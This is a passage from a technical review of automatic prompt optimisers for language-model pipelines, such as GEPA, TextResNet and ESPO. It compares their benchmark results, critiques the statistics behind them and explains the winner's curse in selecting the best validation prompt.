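In step 6, the model is asked to work out the task from the examples, record any specialised facts that later calls may lack, and describe any strategy that could apply more widely. One HotPotQA query module began with the instruction "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA turned this into a page of advice on finding documents that the first search had missed. For example, when a summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the advice is to name the region in the new query.

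Three examples make a noisy acceptance test. If a rewrite has no real effect and the pipeline solves each of the three examples half the time, the new candidate will still score higher than its parent on about 34% of attempts. It then enters the pool and requires a full validation, which takes 300 rollouts on HotPotQA. A useful rewrite may be discarded because it ties with its parent. When the metric is right-or-wrong and the parent has already solved all three examples, no rewrite can pass.

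Most of GEPA's rollouts go to validation. In the HotPotQA run with Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, GEPA used 6,871 rollouts, enough to validate only about 21 new candidates even if every proposal passes the minibatch test. Because the search covers so few candidates and each builds on its parent's text, advice from an early minibatch can remain in the prompts for the rest of the run. Another run that draws different examples may never produce that advice.

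### Choosing a parent from the Pareto front

The simplest way to choose a parent is to take the candidate with the best average score. Agrawal and colleagues found that the optimiser then often gets stuck revising one strategy after it has stopped improving. GEPA instead chooses from the candidates that do best on at least one validation example.

Take three candidates and four validation examples, with a score of 1 for a correct answer. The numbers are invented.

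| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original prompts) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

GEPA first finds the top scorers on each example. These are A and B on example 1, B on examples 2 and 4, and C on example 3. It then removes any candidate that another one *dominates*, meaning the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. B dominates A, so GEPA removes A. B doesn't dominate C, because C solves example 3 and B fails it. The remaining candidates, B and C, form the *Pareto front*.

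GEPA samples the parent in proportion to $f_k$, the number of examples on which candidate $k$ has the top score:

$$P(k) = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}.$$

B leads on three examples and C on one, so GEPA picks B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. It never picks A, although A and C have the same average. Choosing by average would select B every time and ignore whatever in C's prompts solves example 3.

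Ties weaken the preference for stronger candidates. If all three candidates also failed a fifth example, they would share its top score of zero. B's count would rise to 4 and C's to 2, raising C's chance of being chosen from 1/4 to 1/3. With a right-or-wrong metric, many validation examples may be so easy or so hard that every candidate gets the same score, which makes the choice of parent closer to uniformly random.

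Agrawal and colleagues used four pipeline tasks and Qwen3 8B to test GEPA's Pareto rule for choosing which candidate to revise. The original prompts scored 48.84 on average. GEPA averaged 61.28 with the Pareto rule, 54.89 when it always revised the best candidate, and 53.95 when it kept the four best candidates, a form of beam search. The Pareto rule thus accounted for about half of GEPA's improvement on these tasks.

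### GEPA's main results

The full comparison covers six tasks, including HotPotQA and HoVer. IFBench tests whether a model obeys precise constraints on its output. The pipeline for this task answers the request, then rewrites the answer to fit the constraints. In PUPA, a trusted model rewrites a user's request to remove private details before sending it to an outside model. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math are sets of mathematics problems. The system answers each problem with a single call, so these tasks don't test credit assignment between modules.

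These are the test scores with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Task | Original prompts | MIPROv2 | Trace | TextGrad | GEPA | GEPA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 38.00 | 58.00 | 60.33 | 62.33 | 69.00 | 65.67 |
| IFBench | 47.79 | 49.15 | 51.19 | 48.64 | 52.72 | 55.95 |
| HoVer | 46.33 | 48.33 | 46.00 | 47.67 | 51.67 | 56.67 |
| PUPA | 78.57 | 83.37 | 74.18 | 85.68 | 94.47 | 96.46 |
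| AIME-2025 | 49.33 | 51.33 | 45.33 | 46.67 | 59.33 | 59.33 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 61.84 | 60.74 | 63.84 | 64.13 | 64.13 |
| Average | 53.03 | 58.67 | 56.30 | 59.14 | 65.22 | 66.36 |

GEPA without merging beat MIPROv2, Trace and TextGrad on every task. Its average gain of 12.19 points depends heavily on HotPotQA, where the score rose by 31 points. Gains on IFBench, HoVer and LiveBench-Math ranged from 4.9 to 5.9 points. Each task has one score with no error margin, and the AIME figure comes from only 30 problems, each answered five times.

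Agrawal and colleagues matched the budgets closely. GEPA's rollout counts were within about 10% of MIPROv2's, and its runs cost $86 against MIPROv2's $76. But the optimisers didn't all receive the same information. MIPROv2 searches using only scores. Trace and TextGrad received written feedback, but their implementation couldn't give each module its own feedback as GEPA did. On HotPotQA, GEPA's feedback named the documents missing at each stage, which is close to telling the query modules what they should have searched for. Some of GEPA's lead may therefore come from better feedback rather than a better search, so developers who can check only the final answer will probably gain less from GEPA.

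Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) on Qwen3 8B. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights but not its prompts.

| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 64.33 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 28.23 |
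| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 86.26 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 52.40 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task and did better than GEPA only on AIME. Agrawal and colleagues claim that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompts after 678 rollouts. But the whole IFBench run used 3,593, and a developer can't know after 678 that the remaining rollouts won't lead to better prompts. GEPA's full budget averaged 3,936 rollouts over the six tasks, which is still only about one-sixth of GRPO's. GEPA also works with commercial models whose weights developers can't change.

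### When merging makes the pipeline worse

*Merging* combines two candidates that have improved different modules. If one descendant of the original pipeline has a better query prompt and another has a better answer prompt, GEPA can build a child with both, without calling a model to write anything. The parents must share an ancestor and each score at least as well as it did. If both have changed the same module, the child takes the version from the higher-scoring parent. The experiments allowed at most five merges per run. Merging can't help a system with only one prompt, so each of the two mathematics rows has the same score with and without it.

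On GPT-4.1 Mini, merging raised the scores on IFBench, HoVer and PUPA and lowered the score on HotPotQA. On Qwen3 8B, it raised only the HotPotQA score. The IFBench score fell to 28.23, more than 10 points below GEPA without merging and almost 9 points below the original, unoptimised prompts, which scored 36.90.

Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing of the merges and the way the run divided its budget, since they used the same settings for both models. The prompts may also have depended on each other, because a rewriting prompt that developed alongside one answering prompt can fail when it receives answers written in another style. But this doesn't explain how the weak candidate won the final selection, since GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation average and the original pipeline was in the pool throughout. A likely reason is that IFBench's test set uses 58 constraints that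 don't appear in the training or validation data, so a candidate could do well on familiar constraints and badly on new ones.

### Misplaced blame between modules

GEPA updates the modules in turn, whether or not the module being updated caused the failures in the minibatch. If module 1 searches for the wrong astronomer when it is module 2's turn, the reflection step may add advice to module 2's prompt about handling irrelevant passages. The minibatch test rejects some of these changes, but GEPA may keep a change that raises the score by masking another module's fault.

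*TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways TextGrad misattributes errors. In *signal blockage*, criticism becomes so general as it passes back through the pipeline that the query module receives nothing usable. In *downstream over-correction*, the optimiser rewrites the answer module to compensate for bad passages, which can lead it to invent facts. In *upstream pollution*, the answer module misreads good passages, but the optimiser changes the query module anyway.

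TextResNet tries to prevent this by sorting the criticism at every module. A model classifies each error as starting in the current module, in its input, or in both. If the error started in the current module, TextResNet sends a stop signal to the earlier modules. If it started in the input, TextResNet passes the criticism back and leaves the current prompt unchanged. To make the sorting easier, each module adds its contribution to a shared record without changing the earlier text.

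Huang and colleagues give a simplified mathematical argument for the stop signal. Suppose every module adds irrelevant criticism with variance $\sigma^2$ as feedback travels backwards. Without filtering, the total grows in proportion to the number of modules. If each module filters out irrelevant criticism with probability $p$, the total stays below

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\sigma^2$$

however long the pipeline is. With $p = 0.5$ the limit is $\sigma^2$, compared with $5\sigma^2$ for five unfiltered modules. Real criticism is text and has no variance in this sense, so the formula illustrates the argument and doesn't predict how a given pipeline will behave.

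TextResNet also counts the errors that began in each module since its last rewrite and uses the counts to decide which module to rewrite next. If module $k$ has count $\rho_k$, the optimiser chooses it with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\rho_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j/\tau}},$$

where a lower $\tau$ concentrates the effort on the module with the most errors. With counts of 5 for the query module and 3 for the answer module, and $\tau = 1$, the query module gets the next rewrite with probability 0.88. GEPA's rotation would give each module half the rewrites.

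On a five-component HotPotQA pipeline, TextResNet raised F1, a measure of word overlap with the known answer, from 33.92 to 46.23, while TextGrad lowered it to 24.86. Agrawal and colleagues found that TextGrad raised the HotPotQA score from 38.00 to 62.33. The two studies used different pipelines and test questions. Knowing the optimiser and the task was evidently not enough to predict whether scores would rise or fall.

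TextResNet's advantage over MIPRO is much smaller than its advantage over TextGrad. MIPRO scored 44.90 on HotPotQA, and the 1.33-point difference could easily be noise with only 100 test questions. The two also scored nearly the same on biomedical questions, with 60.31 for TextResNet and 60.26 for MIPRO. TextResNet had a clearer lead on code generation, where it passed 37.86% of the tasks and MIPRO passed 33.81%.

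Huang and colleagues added their changes to TextGrad one at a time to see which mattered. The shared record raised the HotPotQA score by 7.29 points, sorting the criticism by 4.54, the stop signal by 1.02 and choosing which component to work on by 8.52. Sending criticism to the right component therefore contributed little until the optimiser also used it to make that choice. They also shuffled the first component's outputs between questions, so that later components received text about a different question. The last component traced the fault to its input in 96% of cases. However, shuffled text is an obvious mismatch, and a slightly incomplete passage would be harder to detect.

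*Optimas* (2025) addresses the same problem with scores. It gives each component its own reward function and tries to align these local rewards with the whole system's result, so that a component's score rises only when the final result should improve too. The optimiser can then test a new query prompt by its local reward, a score the dataset doesn't provide. The same approach can tune components that aren't prompts, such as model weights or the choice of model. *Optimas* reports better results than strong baselines on five tasks. Huang and colleagues object that such rewards need costly supervision for each component. They left Optimas out of their comparison for that reason, so their results don't show which approach identifies the component at fault more accurately.

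### Changing the code around the prompts

Rewording prompts can't fix every failure. If a question needs three searches and the pipeline makes only two, better instructions can't supply the missing passage. *FAPO* (2026), a system from Cisco, therefore lets the optimiser change the pipeline's structure. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs the optimisation in an ordinary code workspace and keeps a record of final outputs, intermediate outputs, configurations and earlier variants. It edits prompts first, and changes the pipeline only if the developer permits it and the record indicates that prompt changes can't remove the main bottleneck.

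FAPO won 9 of 12 comparisons restricted to prompt edits. Its largest gains came on HoVer and IFBench, after it began changing the pipeline's structure. This suggests that the fixed pipeline had limited scores on these two benchmarks more than the wording of the prompts had.

*AutoSaddler* (2026) adjusts the whole *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and connecting software around a language model agent. It diagnoses failures from recorded runs, writes patches, and uses validation to favour changes that should help beyond the run that prompted them. It scored 9.0, 9.6 and 10.0 percentage points higher than the original harness on the agent benchmarks GAIA2, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 7.4, 4.4 and 6.7 points higher than the strongest automated rival.

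Structural edits make the result of an optimisation run harder to predict. An optimiser that changes only prompts leaves the modules, their order and the available tools as the developer wrote them. One that can also edit code may add a model call, alter how a tool behaves or change which module receives which text, so the finished system's cost and possible actions are not fixed in advance.

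## Whether an optimisation run improves the pipeline

Even when an optimiser edits only prompts, its effect on the score is hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that 49% of their 72 runs scored lower than the unoptimised prompts, and they looked for a way to predict which runs would succeed. In separate studies, they tested two assumptions behind tools such as DSPy and TextGrad. The first is that the prompts of different modules interact, so an optimiser has to tune them together. The second is that tuning a single prompt is worthwhile at all. Only the study of interaction used pipelines.

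Zhang and colleagues later revised the paper. They left the main figures unchanged, but identified the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, discussed interaction first and added an explanation for the results.

### Interaction between module prompts

Two prompts interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose the two-module pipeline answers 40% of questions correctly. A new query prompt alone raises this to 46%, and a new answer prompt alone raises it to 45%. Without interaction, the two changes together give 51%. If they give 42%, the prompts interact, and an optimiser that tuned each module separately would end up with a poor pair. In general, the average score of query prompt $i$ with answer prompt $j$ is

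$$\bar{Y}_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the contributions of the two prompts, and $c_{ij}$ is the interaction.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 10 prompts for each of two modules and scored all 100 pairs in six combinations of model and task. The 18,000 evaluations work out to 30 questions per pair in each combination. They then used an analysis of variance to split the variation in scores among the first prompt, the second prompt, their interaction and noise. The interaction accounted for between 0.18% and 2.15% of the variation and was never statistically significant, with every p-value above 0.52.

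Chance alone could produce the 2.15%. After the analysis removes the differences between questions, the 3,000 scores in each combination have 2,970 degrees of freedom, and 9 × 9 = 81 of these belong to the interaction. With pure noise, the interaction would therefore account for up to 81/2,970, or 2.7%, of the variation.

If prompts never interacted, a developer could tune each module separately, and much of the credit-assignment problem would disappear. But a non-significant result doesn't prove independence, because the test pools all 100 pairs while an optimiser searches for one good pair. Suppose one pair scores 20 points higher than the separate effects of its two prompts would predict, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 30 points. With 30 questions per pair, the test would detect this interaction only about one time in five.

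The revised paper's explanation is that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes the model's output similar however the request is phrased. Rewording the query prompt would then barely change what module 2 receives. This is plausible for rewording, but less so for GEPA's page of search advice, which changes what the module searches for.

*MASPO* (2026) argues the opposite, that the optimiser should tune agents' prompts jointly because a new prompt for an early agent changes the inputs of later ones. The inputs do change, but this doesn't imply an interaction in the scores, because a better query may help equally whichever answer prompt follows it. *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* (2026) offers experimental evidence of a related interaction, between prompts and workflow structure, which Zhang and colleagues' test of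 prompt pairs doesn't rule out. Its optimiser kept four candidate workflows while it revised their prompts, and ended with a lower prediction error than a version that chose the workflow first. The preferred workflow could change as the prompts improved.

Interaction is probably strongest when code acts on the wording of a module's output. *Control-Data Flow Separation* (2026) warns that prompts in multi-agent systems may not be safe to edit as ordinary text. If a program continues only when it finds the word "approved" in a reply, a prompt rewrite that changes the reply to "looks good" can stop the whole pipeline. Developers can check their own system with the analysis of variance, which Zhang and colleagues price at $80.

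### What the 49% figure means

Each of the 72 runs in the second study used 20 training questions to tune the prompt for a single model call. The runs covered four tasks and six methods, with three repeats of each combination. The methods were APE, OPRO, a "DSPy-style" method, the evolutionary methods EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder, and PROSE, which the paper introduces. PROSE's selection rule gives 30% of its weight to consistency and worst-case performance, but PROSE was no more robust than the simpler methods. Because the study tuned only single calls and didn't include GEPA or MIPRO, its failure rate isn't an estimate for pipelines or for those two optimisers.

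A failure rate near one half does not show that optimisation does harm. If an optimiser had no effect on average, noise alone would put about half the runs below the baseline. Real gains on some tasks and real losses on others could produce the same rate. The results on HelpSteer2, a dataset of user requests with rated answers, favour the second explanation, because all six methods improved there. The 49% corresponds to 35 of the 72 runs. If none of those 35 was on HelpSteer2, 65% of the 54 runs on the other three tasks failed. The paper's conclusion attributes the 49% to those three tasks, but the 72 runs cover all four.

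Counting failures also treats a loss of 0.1 points the same as a loss of 10. Zhang and colleagues made another 72 runs on Nova Lite, a small Amazon model, and most of the changes in score were tiny. The table gives each task's score with the unoptimised prompt, then the change in points with each method.

| Task | Unoptimised score | APE | OPRO | EvoPrompt | PromptBreeder | DSPy-style | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
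| Feedback-Bench | 80.4 | +0.7 | +1.5 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 70.7 | −1.3 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +2.1 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| WildBench | 64.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.7 | +1.0 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| XSum | 73.5 | +0.4 | 0.0 | −1.7 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

Of the 24 optimised scores on Nova Lite, 14 are below the baseline, 7 are above it and 3 are equal to it. But 17 are within one point of it, so a developer would usually have paid for a run that barely changed the score. The largest loss, 4.4 points, is about twice the largest gain.

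On HelpSteer2, every method improved results with Haiku, but five of the six made them worse with Nova Lite. Success with one model is therefore poor evidence of success with another, even on the same task. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to repeat their tests after every model update and to budget for optimisation as a recurring cost.

Luck doesn't fully explain failed runs. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* examined successive prompt revisions from real optimisation runs, using about 20,000 records, each containing a prompt, a question and whether the answer was correct. The same kind of edit tended to help on some groups of tasks and hurt on others. These associations don't prove that the edits caused the changes, but they give developers a reason to look for task features that predict the result.

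### The headroom test

Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation helps only when high-scoring answers need a format or structure that the model can produce but doesn't use by default. For example, a model may write three sentences unless an instruction tells it to write one. An instruction can't do much for a model that already uses the right format or lacks the knowledge to answer.

Their *headroom test* is a ten-minute check for this kind of unused ability before a developer pays for a full run. The developer could write a prompt that spells out the required format and compare it with the existing prompt on a few dozen examples. A clear improvement would suggest that an optimiser could improve the pipeline too.

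There is little evidence for the test. It comes from four tasks, and only HelpSteer2 improved consistently. HelpSteer2 also differs from the other three in many ways besides its output format. Zhang and colleagues derived the rule from the same results it explains, so it needs a trial on new tasks, with predictions recorded before the optimiser runs.

Results from other studies partly fit the rule. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 250 competition mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The winning prompt specified the answer key's conventions, such as exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had nearly matched the key now matched it. *MAGE* tested a phone assistant that ran on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and was supposed to call a taxi-booking tool for any transport request. The assistant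 did so for 5% of requests before optimisation and 95% on average afterwards.

But "only" is too strong. GEPA's 31-point gain on HotPotQA came with advice about what to search for, which goes well beyond formatting.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, give a more general account that doesn't depend on format. They split the variation in scores into two parts, which one can write as

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \operatorname{Var}_p\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid p]\big) + \mathbb{E}_p\big[\operatorname{Var}(r \mid p)\big].$$

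Here $r$ is the score and $p$ is the prompt. The first term measures how much prompts differ in quality, and the second measures how much the score varies when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. Optimisation works when the first term is large compared with the second, because the optimiser can then distinguish good prompts from those that scored well by chance.

This suggests another quick check, which is to score several quite different prompts several times each and see whether scores vary more between prompts than between repeats of the same prompt. If they don't, an optimiser will mostly be picking prompts that scored well by chance. If they do, the wording matters, but the existing prompt may already be among the best, so the developer also has to see where it ranks.

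### Starting from a bad prompt

A bad starting prompt can create room for improvement. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately started every optimiser from a bad prompt. The prompt for classifying tweets instructed the model to lean towards "negative", and the one for PUPA instructed it to refuse to answer. Each task had one prompt, 70 training examples, 30 validation examples and 500 test questions.

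They also introduced an optimiser, ESPO. GEPA reads a few errors at a time, whereas ESPO collects all the training errors and has a model sort them into three to seven patterns. It then generates candidate prompts in four ways: fixing the diagnosed errors, shortening the prompt, softening rules that the model applies too widely, and adding facts. Finally, it randomly resamples the validation examples 20 times and picks the candidate that wins on the most resamples.

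The table gives test scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main figure comes from one run, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation over three further runs with different seeds.

| Task | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet sentiment | 37.6 | 74.4 ± 1.5 | 68.6 ± 2.2 | 74.8 ± 1.2 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 23.2 | 86.6 ± 1.4 | 89.6 ± 1.5 | 94.5 ± 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 32.6 | 37.2 ± 1.0 | 96.8 ± 0.5 | 96.8 ± 0.4 |
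| HotPotQA | 25.8 | 14.2 ± 0.9 | 44.0 ± 1.8 | 44.8 ± 1.4 |
| ScoNe | 49.0 | 46.4 ± 1.5 | 85.0 ± 2.0 | 89.4 ± 1.2 |
| HoVer | 48.0 | 47.8 ± 1.6 | 53.6 ± 2.4 | 62.4 ± 1.5 |
| PUPA | 1.6 | 1.6 ± 0.1 | 58.8 ± 2.3 | 60.0 ± 1.6 |
| Average | 31.1 | 44.0 | 70.9 | 74.7 |

GEPA improved on the starting prompt in all seven tasks, and its results varied little between seeds, so we can predict with some confidence that it will improve a sufficiently bad prompt. The size of these gains is a poor guide to how much it would improve a prompt that a competent developer has already worked on. Sonnet 4.5 doesn't normally fail two-thirds of school mathematics problems, so much of the GSM8K gain came from reversing the harm done by the experiment's bad starting prompt. MIPROv2 recovered on only two tasks and lost 11.6 points on HotPotQA, which fits the earlier finding that it depends on a good starting instruction.

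ESPO clearly beats GEPA on HoVer, MMLU, ScoNe and the tweets. On the other three tasks, the two are level or differ by no more than the variation between runs. ESPO's prompts were also 47% shorter on average. A length limit on GEPA shortened its prompts by 38% but left average accuracy almost unchanged, so shorter prompts alone don't explain ESPO's lead.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other models, using the same set of starting prompts for each. On GSM8K, two of the models had almost no room to improve from the same 637-character prompt, while the other two had a great deal.

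| Model | Starting prompt | GEPA | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Mistral 14B | 93.4 | 92.8 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 15.0 | 35.4 | 91.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0 | 90.0 | 92.4 |

Headroom therefore depends on the combination of model, task and prompt. Liu and colleagues attribute Qwen3's low starting score to a mismatch in output format, the kind of fault that Zhang and colleagues' rule describes. Haiku 4.5 is the model from the coin-flip study, but here GEPA raised its score on six of the seven tasks and left the seventh unchanged. The two studies used different methods and tasks, so the bad starting prompts may not fully explain the difference in results.

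With Gemma, Mistral and Qwen3, GEPA scored below the starting prompt in 9 of 21 comparisons. Seven of these losses are on four tasks where GEPA's prompts for the three models have exactly the same lengths as its prompts for Sonnet 4.5, although Liu and colleagues describe a fresh run for each model. If the prompts came from the Sonnet runs, these seven losses show that a prompt tuned for one model can lower another model's score, not that optimisation failed.

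*Beyond the Answer* (2026) used GEPA to tune prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2. With the same model, the tuned prompts scored 100% on algebra questions and 94.4% on graduate-level science questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a hand-written prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning scored higher than GEPA's prompts on both sets of questions.

### Optimising teams of agents

Unlike the coin-flip study, *MAS-PromptBench* optimises systems that make many calls. It covers nine reasoning, coding and tool-use tasks and four ways of organising a team of agents. The agents can work in parallel and vote, pass work along a chain, report to a coordinator, or all exchange messages. An adapted version of GEPA tuned their prompts one at a time, using the whole team's score and each agent's traces.

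Optimisation raised the score of a single agent by 4.2 points on average. The gain was 2.3 points when all agents exchanged messages, 1.6 with a coordinator and 0.5 in a chain, while voting teams lost 0.5. Of the 36 combinations of team and task, 16 improved, 8 got worse and 12 didn't change. The unchanged scores probably come from runs that kept the original prompts. Allowing a run to keep them prevents many bad deployments, which may partly explain why only 22% of these results fell below the baseline, compared with 49% in the coin-flip study.

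Results ranged from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 24. The largest gain came on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, where a chain of agents built with the CrewAI framework rose from 60% to 84%. A chain built with another framework, LangGraph, started at 84% on the same task and fell to 80%. On programming problems, the CrewAI chain rose from 62% to 80% and the LangGraph chain from 82% to 84%. In both cases the optimiser brought a weak system up to roughly where a better one had started. The BFCL scores are all multiples of four, which suggests a test of 25 items, so the largest gain would amount to six items.

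*MAS-PromptBench* concludes that optimisation works better when agents exchange structured messages with fixed fields. On HotPotQA and a set of coding problems, the average gain was 1.6 points with free text and 4.3 with structured messages. But structured messages also lowered the starting score from 21.1 to 17.9. After optimisation with GEPA, the free-text teams averaged 22.8 and the structured teams 22.1, so the larger gain didn't produce a better system. Results with an adapted version of MIPRO give the conclusion stronger support, as the free-text teams finished at 21.3 and the structured teams at 24.1.

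Larger teams seemed harder to improve. The average gain on the same two tasks fell from 2.4 points with two agents to 0.6 with four, and became a loss of 0.9 with eight and 2.1 with ten. Much of this decline comes from coordinated teams on HotPotQA. Without them, the average gain would be 2.0 points with four agents and 0.3 with eight.

None of these figures has an error margin, and the benchmark's HotPotQA results suggest that the margins would be wide. The benchmark reports these results for the four kinds of team once when comparing teams and again when comparing message formats. Fully connected teams gained 12 points in the team comparison but lost 2 in the message-format comparison, with free-text messages. Coordinated teams lost 9 points in the first and gained 1 in the second. If the set-ups were the same, the variation between runs is as large as most of the effects in the benchmark.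 If the set-ups differed, that difference affected the results more than the arrangement of the team did.

### When the starting prompt wins

*MAGE*, a small single-author preprint from July 2026, contains the worst average result for GEPA among these studies. Over five seeds, GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, averaged 62.4% on 50 hard arithmetic problems with a plain starting prompt and 34.0% with prompts from a reimplementation of GEPA. A fixed prompt written for mathematics scored 70.0% without optimisation. The reimplementation ran for only three iterations on 30 training problems.

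The preprint attributes GEPA's 28-point drop to overfitting, but its figures don't fit that explanation well. An overfitted prompt should do well on the training problems, and GEPA solved only 40% of them in the one run with a published history. The starting prompt solved 33.3% of them in that run, about half its success rate on the test. The training problems may have been harder, or the program may have scored the two sets differently. The appendix also marks some of the other optimisers' training scores for checking, since 41.7% is impossible with 30 problems. The drop is therefore weak evidence about GEPA. The preprint's advice to compare an optimised prompt with a good fixed one is easy to follow and doesn't depend on the disputed numbers.

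*MAGE* also extends GEPA with a memory of earlier runs, a selection rule that weighs accuracy against length and safety, and a judge that recalibrates itself. The preprint claims that such parts combine to produce variation nobody could predict from each part alone. Its evidence is that scores had a standard deviation of 7.0 points for GEPA and 2.8 for the version with the new judge, which it adds to get 9.8, while the full system showed only 7.3. Standard deviations don't add in this way. For independent sources of variation, the variances add, which gives

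$$\sqrt{7.0^2 + 2.8^2} \approx 7.5,$$

close to the observed 7.3. Even this calculation is rough, because the version with the new judge already contains the whole GEPA loop. Five runs also measure a standard deviation poorly. An observed value of 7.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 4 to 21.

A second experiment gives the claim a little more support. When the optimiser wrote five candidates per round instead of three, the average score rose from 39.3% to 55.6% and the standard deviation from 4.7 to 17.5 points. The five-candidate version ran on only three seeds, and the preprint calls the result preliminary.

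### Variation between runs

Published estimates of how much the final score varies between seeds differ widely. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) ran MIPROv2 and SIMBA, another DSPy optimiser, with three seeds each on Qwen3-32B. Scores varied by less than 2% in most settings. Liu and colleagues report similar standard deviations for GEPA, between 0.5 and 2.4 points.

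*How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) reports up to 20% variability over ten runs of a method based on textual gradients. It attributes this to the method learning from very few examples and sometimes overfitting the validation set. The paper's main results are the best of several runs, so a single run is likely to do worse.

Small training sets may also explain why *MAGE* found a spread of 7.0 points for GEPA. Little of that came from the models' unstable replies, since the unchanged starting prompt varied by only 2.7 points. One run is enough to show that a 10-point gain isn't luck when the spread is 2 points, but it can't distinguish a true average gain of 5 points from none when the spread is 7.

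A significance test on a single run evaluates only the prompt which that run produced. GEPA's improvement on the mathematics problems with DeepSeek had a p-value of 0.0047, which is good evidence that this prompt beats the original on similar problems. As *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* points out, it doesn't show that another run would find an equally good prompt. A developer who will deploy one prompt and leave it unchanged mainly needs a test like this. Anyone who plans to optimise again after each model update, or wants to choose between optimisers, also needs repeated runs.

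### Newer models

No published test seems to have optimised a pipeline's prompts for a frontier model of 2026. Recent studies use these models in other roles. In *RLPE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reads the failures and writes the prompt revisions for GEPA and TextGrad. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models detect invented citations, GEPA improved Claude Haiku 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.7 with the default prompt still caught far more of them at a similar rate of false alarms. On this task, choosing a stronger model helped more than optimising a weaker model's prompt, although *HALLMARK* did not optimise the prompt for Opus.

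Newer models could make an optimisation run more or less likely to improve the pipeline. If they choose the right format without being told, optimisers lose a common source of gains, which is specifying the format. But an optimiser's instructions may help more if newer models follow long, detailed prompts more reliably.

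## Choosing the best-scoring prompt and the gap on new data

At the end of a run, the optimiser returns the candidate with the highest validation score. On average, that score overstates the pipeline's accuracy on new data, because every validation score depends partly on luck and the highest has usually benefited from it more than the others. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

### Why the winner's score is too high

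Suppose an optimiser proposes 20 candidates that would each answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run, and scores them on 30 validation examples. The standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{30}} \approx 0.089,$$

or 8.9 percentage points. For $K$ candidates with true accuracy $p$ and $n$ examples, the highest score will average about

$$p + \kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

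where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 candidates $\kappa_K$ is about 1.87, so the winner should show about 77%. The developer sees a 17-point improvement, although no candidate is better than any other. The table gives the winner's expected score for other numbers of candidates and examples.

| Candidates | 30 examples | 300 examples |
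|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 63% |
| 20 | 77% | 65% |
| 100 | 82% | 67% |

The calculation assumes that each candidate's luck is independent, as if each had its own 30 questions. Optimisers usually score the full candidates on the same examples, which weakens the effect. If those examples happen to be easy, every score rises and no candidate gains an advantage. Candidates that are rewrites of one instruction also tend to get the same questions right.

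In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the difference in correctness between such a rewrite and the prompt it would replace, and found a variance of roughly 0.03 to 0.2 per question. The variance would be 0.48 for two unrelated prompts with 60% accuracy. If the 20 candidates differed from one another only as much as these rewrites did, the winner would score between 64% and 71% instead of 77%. Its score would still be too high on an easy validation set and too low on a hard one, but those errors cancel out over many sets.

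Real candidates also differ in quality, so choosing the best scorer does find better prompts. Suppose 20 independent candidates have true accuracies that average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner would then score about 79% on 30 examples, 19 points above the average, but its true accuracy would be about 65%, a real improvement of 5 points.

### Reported and real gains

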